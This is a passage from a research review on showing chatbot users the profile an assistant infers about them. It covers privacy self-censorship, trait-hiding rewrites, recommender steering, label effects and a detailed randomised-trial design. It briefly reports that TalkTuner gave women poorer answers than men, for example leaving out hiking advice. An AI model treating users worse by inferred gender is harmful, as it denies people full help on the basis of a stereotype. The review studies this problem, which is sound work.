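Everyone used the panel second, so practice or growing suspicion about the study's purpose may explain some of the change. The researchers also planted the personal details. The most important limitation for a profile display is that the panel flagged details stated in a message, not those a model could infer from it. It would catch a street address but miss a remark about night shifts that suggested a low income.

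Privacy tools built into conversational agents may teach people new ways to protect sensitive information. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), all the students already knew that they could leave such information out, but only three suggested disguising it, for instance with a placeholder or a fake name. After using a privacy tool, all of them suggested disguising it.

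A seven-month diary in *I, Robot?* (2025) shows how knowing about data collection might change what people say over a longer period. The diarist recorded how their speech changed while a personalised communication aid learned from their conversations. Within two weeks they were avoiding certain words and phrases. They later held back jokes with close friends, thinking, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me." This is one person's experience, and because the aid was going to reproduce their way of talking, they had more reason to censor themselves than most users of an assistant do.

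### Rewriting a message to hide a trait

People may find it hard to hide information even when they know what they want to hide. The 240 American adults in the 2025 survey were poor at guessing what a language model could infer from a comment. After each guess, Wang and colleagues revealed the attribute and asked the participant to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it, while keeping the meaning. They then reran the inference on the new text.

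Only 28% of participants' rewrites hid the intended attribute. ChatGPT, given the same comment and told which attribute to hide, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal information from prompts, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced details with placeholders and 12% when it made the details more general. These two rates cover only the 78% of comments in which Rescriber found something to change. If the rest count as failures, the rates fall to about 19% and 9%. Rescriber's designers meant it to catch explicit details such as names, so this was a hard test for it.

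Wang and colleagues also classified the strategies used in 124 of the participants' rewrites. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and some rewrites used more than one strategy.

| Strategy | Rewrites that used it | Rewrites that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 27 (36%) |
| Deleting words | 41 | 26 (63%) |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 16 (67%) |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 10 (71%) |
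| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 7 (58%) |

These success rates are too high, because the researchers picked the sample to contain about as many successes as failures. Adjusting roughly for the real success rate of 28% gives about 18% for paraphrasing and just under half for adding ambiguity. The numbers are too small to rank the other four strategies, but paraphrasing, the most popular strategy, clearly did worst.

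Paraphrasing often failed because it kept the revealing details. One comment revealed the writer's location by describing a ghost in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept mentions of an executed monarch and ornate halls, and the model still identified Munich. A participant did better by calling it a "local ghost story spot" and changing the monarch to a man. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married.

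A profile panel would name the inferred attribute, which is the same help these participants had. But it would usually name it too late, because the assistant makes the inference after the user sends the message. To help people rewrite, a panel would have to check the draft before they send it, as the one in the student experiment did, and preferably show which words led to the inference.

Automatic rewriting may soon make this much easier. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* trained open models to reword people's ChatGPT queries, and more than 94% of the new versions kept sensitive information from being attributed to the user. This can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 50%, because the messages and the test were different. Both studies checked that the new text stayed close in meaning to the original, but a close rewording may still get a worse answer. For example, a tax question that no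 longer reveals the writer's occupation could get the wrong advice.

### Steering a recommender

People who know that an algorithm is learning from them can also try to influence what it learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call this strategization. They adapted a model from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) in which a user sees a series of items and responds to each. If Z is an item, B is the response and U is how much the user enjoys the result, two kinds of user choose differently:

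- Naive user: choose each B to maximise U(Z, B) for the current item.
- Strategic user: choose responses to maximise the expected total U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) over all T items.

Suppose watching a cat video is worth 1 point of enjoyment but fills the feed with cats, making each of the next ten videos worth 0.2 points less. The naive user watches it, while the strategic user skips it because watching would gain 1 point and lose 2. The algorithm then wrongly infers that the strategic user doesn't like cats.

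To see whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed data from 657 people. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the researchers were studying the general population's tastes. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. In fact, the player chose songs at random for everyone.

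Participants who heard about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who heard only about listening time. Those who heard only about listening time also rated about three fewer songs than those who heard nothing. Some participants may have taken the message about likes as a request to use the buttons, but that can't explain this second difference. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't.

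Most of this behaviour may have been honest. Someone who presses "like" more often because likes matter is giving the algorithm clearer information. The researchers didn't know which songs people enjoyed, so they couldn't count how many people misled the algorithm, but comments in a survey afterwards show that some did. One person pressed "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated to hear more punk, and others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones.

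About 47% of participants said they steered algorithms in their everyday lives. This figure is very rough because ChatGPT's estimates varied across ten classifications of the answers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

People have a stronger reason to shape a profile when they apply for a job. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies with 13,342 participants, in settings that included applications for jobs, college places and a pool of research participants. People presented themselves as more analytical when they thought an AI would assess them. In one study they rated how analytically they approach tasks, averaging 5.85 out of 7 with an AI assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.42 with none.

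These shifts are modest, but they could matter near a cut-off. When the researchers set an illustrative pass mark of 6, 27% of participants would have passed only with the AI assessor. People were acting on a guess about what an AI values, and the effect disappeared when the researchers asked them to consider why that guess might be wrong. A profile display could similarly reduce mistaken attempts to please an assistant, or it could show people more precisely what to fake.

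Asking for too much personal information can also lead people to give false answers. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), 50 people saw a form requesting personal details, and only 12 filled in any of it. The three who completed every field all gave false demographic information, while the other nine answered accurately. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but their answers show that a complete profile can still be inaccurate.

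### Setting gender to male to get a better answer

Some women got better answers from TalkTuner by setting their gender to male. One said she had felt "an extra filter" over the chatbot that might be keeping information from her. Another, who got fuller answers, asked the chatbot, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?"

It seems reasonable for a woman to tell the chatbot she is male when it gives women worse answers. Gender has little bearing on whether a hike is worth recommending, so changing the setting removes a distortion from her answer. Nobody else relies on the setting being true, and its only purpose is to help her. If the company objects, it could remove the reason to lie by giving women equally good answers.

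The case is weaker when the trait matters to the answer. A woman who asks about the dose of a medicine or exercise after pregnancy could get harmful advice from an assistant that takes her for a man. If the assistant stores her profile, a setting she changed for a hiking trip might still apply weeks later, when she asks about her health. Holmov and colleagues found that changing one attribute can also alter others, so she might get answers meant for someone who differs from her in several ways. Some users also want answers tailored to their gender. The man who kept getting dresses as outfit suggestions would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men.

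Feigning also helps only women who find the control, suspect bias and take the time to compare answers. Others still get the shorter answer, and the company may hear fewer complaints because the people most likely to notice the problem have found a way around it. Switching the setting is a sensible way to improve one answer if the trait is irrelevant and the user switches it back, but it is a poor substitute for fixing the assistant.

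### Taking a label as a description of oneself

The responses described so far change what the assistant knows about the user, but a profile may also change the user. Most of the evidence for this comes from advertising. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) found that a targeted ad can act as a label for the person who sees it, even if the ad doesn't explicitly label them.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes several experiments. In one, 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw an ad for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Some read that they were shown the ad because of their browsing, some read that it was because of their age and gender, and others got no explanation.

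Students who thought their browsing had triggered the ad were more likely to say that it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food and that they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Thinking the ad was targeted by age and gender had no such effect, presumably because being a 20-year-old woman says little about someone's taste in restaurants. Everyone saw the same ad, so the browsing label had this effect even though it wasn't based on anything the students had done.

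The effect can extend beyond the advertised product. In another experiment, people who saw an ad for a green product, supposedly chosen based on their behaviour, felt more environmentally conscious and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. But the label had to be plausible, so ads for outdoor equipment had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors.

An assistant's profile could influence people more than an ad does, because it states the label outright and draws on months of conversation. But that directness might also make the label easier to reject. If the pattern carries over, the entries most likely to change people would be the half-true ones, such as "adventurous" for someone who hikes twice a year. Whether the change is good for the user depends on the label. "Adventurous" might encourage someone to take up a hobby they come to love, while "bad with numbers"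 might put them off a course they could have passed.

### How a display can change its own measured accuracy

If users can edit their profiles, a company might treat their edits as the truth, both to measure how accurate its inferences are and to improve them. If some users deliberately make false edits, those measurements could be wrong and the inferences could get worse.

Suppose 100 users write in a similar style, and 80 of them are women. The assistant labels all 100 as female. The 20 men see the mistake and correct it, so the settings are accurate and the method's measured accuracy is 80%. Then 40 of the women discover that they get fuller answers when the setting is male, so they change theirs too. The company retrains its method to predict the most common setting for people who write in this style, which is now male.

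| Stage | Label the method gives all 100 users | Accuracy measured against settings | Accuracy measured against actual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The men correct their settings | Female | 80% | 80% |
| 40 women switch to male | Female | 40% | 80% |
| The company retrains the method | Male | 60% | 20% |

Measured accuracy halves between the first two rows, although the method is unchanged and works as well as before. Retraining then appears to raise accuracy from 40% to 60%, but it makes the method much worse. The retrained method would label the next woman who writes in this style as a man, even if she has never touched the controls. She might get fuller answers about hiking and worse ones about medicine, and she wouldn't know why.

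Fewer false settings would do less damage. If only 10 women had switched, 70 of the 100 settings would still be female. The retrained method would label most people correctly, but with lower confidence.

Women could also feign by changing how they write instead of using the controls. If 40 of them wrote in a style that the original method labelled as male, and the 20 men wrote as before, the method's accuracy against actual gender would fall from 80% to 40% without any change to the method itself.

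Conforming to a profile, by contrast, raises its measured accuracy. Suppose an assistant labels 100 people as adventurous travellers and 60 of them agree. After seeing the label for a few months, 15 of the other 40 start asking about mountain treks and come to agree with it. Measured accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, again with no change to the method, and the new questions give the assistant more evidence that its original labels were correct.

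## Measurements that would show a real benefit

People who try a profile display may say that they like it, want it again, feel in control and trust the assistant more. Designers need this feedback, since users won't read a display they dislike, but it doesn't show that the display helps users judge the assistant's answers.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found that people can be just as satisfied with useless information as with useful information. In the experiment, 189 people in the United States practised choosing the best age for invented people to claim Social Security, the state pension. After each practice question, one group saw an explanation that taught them about the rules, another saw a placebo explanation containing nothing new, and a third saw none. Everyone then answered ten more questions without help. The two groups given explanations were about equally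 satisfied, but the group given useful ones made smaller errors (p = .0025). *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found the same in an experiment with chess puzzles.

Users' feeling of control is also weak evidence that seeing the profile improves their trust calibration. Kosch and colleagues cite research on social media in which news feed settings made users more satisfied even when the settings did nothing.

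*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure skill with AI, describes a three-question trust scale whose scores change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy. But in a trial of profile displays, every group should use the same assistant, so a difference in average trust wouldn't show which group's trust was better calibrated.

### Five versions of one assistant

A randomised trial could compare five groups. In every group, the assistant would infer a profile and adapt its answers to it in the same way, except where a user used the controls to override an attribute.

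| Arm | What participants see beside the chat | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | Nothing | | |
| True profile | The profile that is shaping the answers | No display | The whole effect of showing the profile |
| Sham profile | Entries borrowed from other people, shown as the participant's own | No display | The effect of seeing any profile |
| | | True profile | Whether the contents matter |
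| True profile with evidence | The same, plus the messages behind each inference | True profile | What the evidence adds |
| Controls only | Menus for setting budget, expertise and so on, with no sign of what the assistant has inferred | No display | The effect of being able to change the profile |

A "true" profile here is one that matches what the model uses, even where it is wrong about the user. To check this, researchers would have to change each attribute inside the model and confirm that its answers change, so they would need an open model or a company's cooperation. Without the check, a disappointing result could mean either that showing users a profile doesn't improve trust calibration or that the study showed them the wrong profile.

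The evidence arm is harder to build for a profile read from activations, because the profile doesn't come with source messages. One solution is to remove each message in turn and see which removal changes the inference. Seeing the evidence may make people less trusting, which could be a good sign. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more.

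The sham panel also has to be believable. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* created mismatched donation appeals by reversing the reader's profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might get an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. That works when the profile is hidden, but he would notice at once if a panel displayed it. A better sham would keep the user's real entries for age and gender, take the rest from another user's panel, and update as often as the real one. Some borrowed entries will fit by chance, and researchers should count them because a mostly accurate sham is a weak test.

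None of the five arms combines a display with controls, as TalkTuner did. A sixth arm would show whether the two work better together.

### Questions the profile should not affect

The most informative questions have one correct answer for everybody, but the assistant sometimes answers them differently depending on who it thinks is asking. One example is whether airlines fly direct from Los Angeles to Honolulu. Researchers could find others by asking the assistant several hundred factual questions under different profiles. They would also need to ask each question several times under the same profile, since chatbots vary their answers anyway. They should then choose a set of questions that the assistant gets wrong about equally often under each kind of profile.

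These questions should depend on the borrowed entries, such as budget, so that the comparison between true and sham panels is fair. A user whose true panel reads "budget: low" then has a reason to check the claim about flights, while a user with a sham panel may not.

The other half of the questions should be unrelated to the profile, such as what a liquid's boiling point is, and the assistant should be wrong as often as in the first half. The panel's contents can't help anyone judge these answers. If people with a panel accept more or fewer of them than people without one, the panel is changing their attitude to the assistant in general.

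### Did users accept the right answers?

The main outcome for calibration is the acceptance gap, which is the share of right answers that users accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Researchers should calculate it separately for the two kinds of question.

Researchers first have to decide how to distinguish users who accept the assistant's answer from those who already agreed with it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants could give their own answer before seeing the AI's. But making people decide first was one of the methods that reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. If everyone in the trial had to do this, there might be little over-reliance left for the profile panel to reduce.

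*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to avoid this by having a separate group answer the questions without AI. If 60% of that group give a different answer from the assistant's, but only 24% of people who see the assistant's answer do, then seeing it reduced disagreement by 36 of a possible 60 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 60%. This method gives a rate for each question but not for each person, so a trial could ask participants for first answers on a random fifth of the questions and use the separate group for the rest.

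Researchers should report d′ as well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) pairs d′ with a second measure, the criterion, which captures how willing someone is to let answers through:

c = −½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share to a z-score, and a higher c means the user accepts answers more readily. In the earlier invented example, c is 0.75 with no display, 1.21 with the reassuring display and 0.21 with the informing one. A user who rejects all or none of the wrong answers would get an infinite z-score. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers.

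A more basic objection is that accepting a wrong answer can be sensible. If the assistant is right 95% of the time about train fares and the user knows nothing about them, the user should accept its answers, including the occasional wrong one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They split a person's shortfall into two parts:

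- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

B is the person's actual score, Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as that person does, and R is the ideal decision-maker's score. Δ is R minus the score of the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it.

Suppose the better simple policy scores 70, the ideal is 80, and a user scores 72 while siding with the AI at a rate that would have allowed 78. The reliance loss is 0.2 and the discrimination loss is 0.6. This user's main problem is following the AI on the wrong questions, which a profile panel might fix. Telling them how accurate the AI is overall would do little.

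### Can users predict a different answer?

Someone who understands how a profile affects the assistant should be able to predict what it would say to a user with a different profile. Participants could read a question and the assistant's answer, then predict whether the answer would change if the profile read "budget: high". Researchers would run the question again under that profile and score the prediction.

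Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, show why users' confidence is a poor substitute for their measured accuracy. They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

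Before seeing any explanation, people in this study correctly predicted the assistant's answers 82% of the time on the easiest type of question and 36% on the hardest. When an altered question was nearly the same as the original, many people predicted the same answer and were right. A trial should therefore use questions where the answer changes about half the time, so that always predicting "no change" is right only about half the time. Participants also need a clear instruction, as in this study, to predict what the assistant would say rather than what is true.

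*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the same two-step method, in which only the explanation is added at the second step. In a trial with separate arms, researchers could instead compare first predictions between arms, which avoids practice effects. They should watch the evidence arm for harm. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models trained to give them made strong predictors worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The predictors were other language models, so people might react differently.

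### Persuasion, worry and withholding

Users can recognise a tailored message without resisting it, so a trial should measure how far their attitudes move. It should also separate resistance to tailoring from resistance to messages in general. Suppose that without a panel, a tailored message moves opinions by 9 points and a generic one by 7. With a panel, those effects fall to 6 and 5. The tailored message has lost 3 points, but the generic one has lost 2, so only 1 point reflects resistance to tailoring. The other 2 reflect general resistance, which might apply equally to good advice.

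Tailored messages may be more vivid than generic ones, so it would be useful to also test messages tailored to somebody else, which share that vividness without fitting the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* used all three kinds and let people give part of a real 10-cent bonus to charity. The bonus was small, but donating from it still cost people more than ticking a box would.

To test whether worry about privacy matches exposure, researchers could take a dozen attributes and record which ones the assistant has inferred, how sensitive the participant considers each and how worried they are about it. Exposure would be high for a sensitive attribute that the assistant has inferred, and each participant's score would be the correlation between worry and exposure across the attributes. A woman would score badly if she worried about her location, which the assistant has not inferred, but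 not about her income, which it has. If a panel showing her inferred profile made her worry about her income instead, and just as much, her average worry would stay the same and her score would improve.

People with a true panel have an advantage because they can read what the assistant has inferred. A fairer test of what they have learned would give everyone new messages and ask what a model could infer from those messages, using the weighted score that Wang and colleagues developed. Comparing worry between arms at the end would also avoid relying on before-and-after changes, which the same team found hard to interpret.

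To measure self-presentation, researchers need to know what participants left out. Before the trial, each participant could list facts relevant to the tasks, such as a bad knee for an exercise plan. Researchers would count how many of these facts the participant told the assistant and how many the participant falsified. They would then resend the request with the missing facts included and have raters compare the two answers without knowing which was which. If the answer to the fuller request is no better, the participant kept those facts private without getting a worse answer.

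Researchers should report all these results by demographic group. TalkTuner's panel was less accurate for women than for men, so a similar display might, for example, widen men's acceptance gap by 15 points and shrink women's by 5. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average would rise by 5 points, hiding the decline among women. Researchers should also report results by whether the panel was accurate about the person, since wrong entries may be the most useful.

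### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two arms, the usual formula is:

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people per arm, and d is the difference between the arms' averages divided by the standard deviation. *Statistical primer* gives the two constants. For a two-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.960, which sets how far from zero a result must be to count as significant. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842, which sets how much farther from zero the true effect must be for four trials in five to be significant. The formula includes a 2 because both arms' averages are uncertain, and d is squared because that uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of n.

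The numerator is about 15.7, so detecting an effect of d = 0.46 requires about 74 people per arm, and detecting d = 0.2 requires about 392. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that halving the effect size quadruples the required sample size.

The larger figure, 392 people per arm, is the sensible one. The 0.46 comes from trust ratings in Karny and colleagues' chart experiment, which probably overstate the chart's effect, and nothing suggests that a panel would change the acceptance gap as much. Five arms of 392 make 1,960 people, more than six times the average of 309 in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. If the researchers also corrected for the five comparisons in the table by testing each at 1%, they would need about 584 people per arm, or 2,920 in total.

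Some outcomes need far more participants. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns that samples must grow when a study compares separate groups or tests an interaction, meaning whether one effect depends on something else. To detect a d = 0.2 difference between men and women in a panel's effect, the trial would need about 1,570 people per arm, four times as many as for the main effect. It would need even more for smaller groups. With 392 per arm, the results for each group are best treated as estimates with wide intervals, though they could still reveal a large harm.

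A benefit would be hardest to detect in persuasion. In the largest experiment so far, personal information made political messages more persuasive by only about 0.02 standard deviations. If each person saw one message, detecting the effect of a panel that removed that whole advantage would take more than 300,000 people. With an advantage of 0.22, the estimate from the GPT-4 debates, it would take about 2,600 across two arms. Researchers should therefore use a pilot to find messages for which tailoring clearly works, and show each participant several. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* showed everyone six appeals and chose its sample size by simulating the whole design beforehand. A trial of the panel would be complicated enough to need the same kind of simulation.

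### Why weeks are better than one session

Measuring each person over several sessions makes the acceptance gap much less noisy. Suppose each session has 20 questions that the profile affects, and the assistant gets 6 of them wrong. For someone who accepts answers at the same rates as the invented user does without the display, chance alone would give the measured gap a standard deviation of about 21 points over one session and about 11 over four. If people's underlying gaps also have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting an effect that takes 392 people per arm with one session would take about 195 with four.

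A trial lasting several weeks would also show whether people learn to use the panel or stop looking at it. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time. The trial could compare the first and last sessions with the panel, then remove it for one more session, as Shymanski and colleagues did with their explanations, to see whether people had learned anything that lasted.

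Each person should stay in one arm throughout. Switching arms halfway, as in the sensor experiment by Wei and colleagues, would mix the effect of the panel with the effect of time. The main risk over several weeks is that people drop out. If an accurate panel upsets some users and they leave, those who remain will look more comfortable than the full group was. Researchers should report who left each arm, and recruit about 490 people per arm if they expect a fifth to leave.

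### What different results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Trust rises equally with true and sham profiles, and the acceptance gap stays the same | Seeing any profile reassures people |
| The gap widens with the true profile only, and only where the profile affects answers | People are using the profile to judge answers |
| The gap widens equally with true and sham profiles, on both kinds of question | A panel reminds people to check, and a simple reminder might work as well |
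| People accept fewer right and wrong answers, and d′ stays the same | The panel makes people suspicious in general |
| The gap is wider with the true profile than with the sham, but no wider than with no display | The sham did harm and the true profile did no good |
| Controls alone widen the gap as much as the true profile does | People can find the problem by comparing answers, without seeing the profile |

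Only the second result would be good evidence for displaying profiles. It would count as a success even if trust fell.

On the fifth measurement, a display should have to beat both a sham and no display, because beating a sham alone is a lower standard than it sounds. In the Social Security experiment, people given useful explanations made clearly smaller errors than those given placebos, but their advantage over people given no explanation could have been chance (p = .07). They did earn higher bonuses than both groups.

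The first result requires evidence that the true and sham profiles had nearly the same effect, which a non-significant difference alone doesn't provide. With 392 people per arm, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Researchers should decide before the trial how small a difference must be to count as negligible.

### Showing people a false profile

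A sham profile deceives people about themselves, and over several weeks some of them may come to act on a false label.

*How to set up a psychedelic study* (2025) considers deceptive placebos more acceptable when participants are neither expecting an effective treatment nor missing out on one. People in the sham arm, who see a false panel, lose nothing they already had, since no mainstream assistant seems to list its inferences about users. But the false panel could harm them if it reassured them while they were using the assistant for real medical or financial decisions during the trial.

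Wei and colleagues set reasonable limits when they hid their sensors from participants. They kept the deception to two short conversations, asked about everyday opinions instead of personal health or money matters, let people stop at any time and explained everything afterwards. A sham profile used for weeks needs stricter rules. Researchers should leave out health, sexuality, religion and anything insulting, and combine entries from several people so that the profile doesn't identify any of them. Afterwards, they should show participants their real profiles and correct any wrong answers the participants accepted.

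Researchers could also tell everyone at the start that some people will see inaccurate profiles. This removes much of the deception, but it could make people in every arm with a panel more suspicious and so hide some of a true profile's benefit. The warning is probably still worthwhile, because participants who discovered an inaccurate profile halfway through without having been warned would be even more suspicious.

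The control group could see a panel of true but irrelevant entries, such as "usually writes in the evening", instead of a sham profile. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues similarly gave their control group truthful feedback about a trait unrelated to the ads. This design would show whether the mere presence of a panel raises trust, without telling anyone anything false. It couldn't show what happens when people believe a wrong profile, so a cautious team might start with it and add the sham only if the assistant's actual profile seems to help.

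### Realism and cost

Experiments on reliance are often unlike ordinary life. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, 7 used a simulated AI, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. A trial of profile displays has an advantage here because everyone is an expert on their own budget and goals. Participants could also use the assistant for their own low-stakes errands between sessions, so that its profile of them comes from real conversations. The scored questions would still be artificial, but a bonus for good decisions would give participants some reason to care.

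The panel would also be in plain view, unlike the profile pages that most people never find. Recording how often participants look at it would help estimate the effect of a panel that users have to open.

The cost is moderate. Paying 1,960 people for four one-hour sessions at $18 an hour, the rate Wang and colleagues paid, would cost about $141,000, before staff and computing. A team with less money could begin with only the no-display, true-profile and sham conditions, for about $85,000.

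Replacing the participants with language models would be far cheaper, and some researchers have tried this in studies of explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) collected 2,730 judgments from two models standing in for non-expert readers of energy forecasts. Written explanations made the models more confident but not more accurate, and placebo text also raised their confidence. People respond similarly, and such a test might rule out a bad panel early. But when Hong and Roth compared a model's yes-or-no predictions with those of their human participants, the two matched only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.
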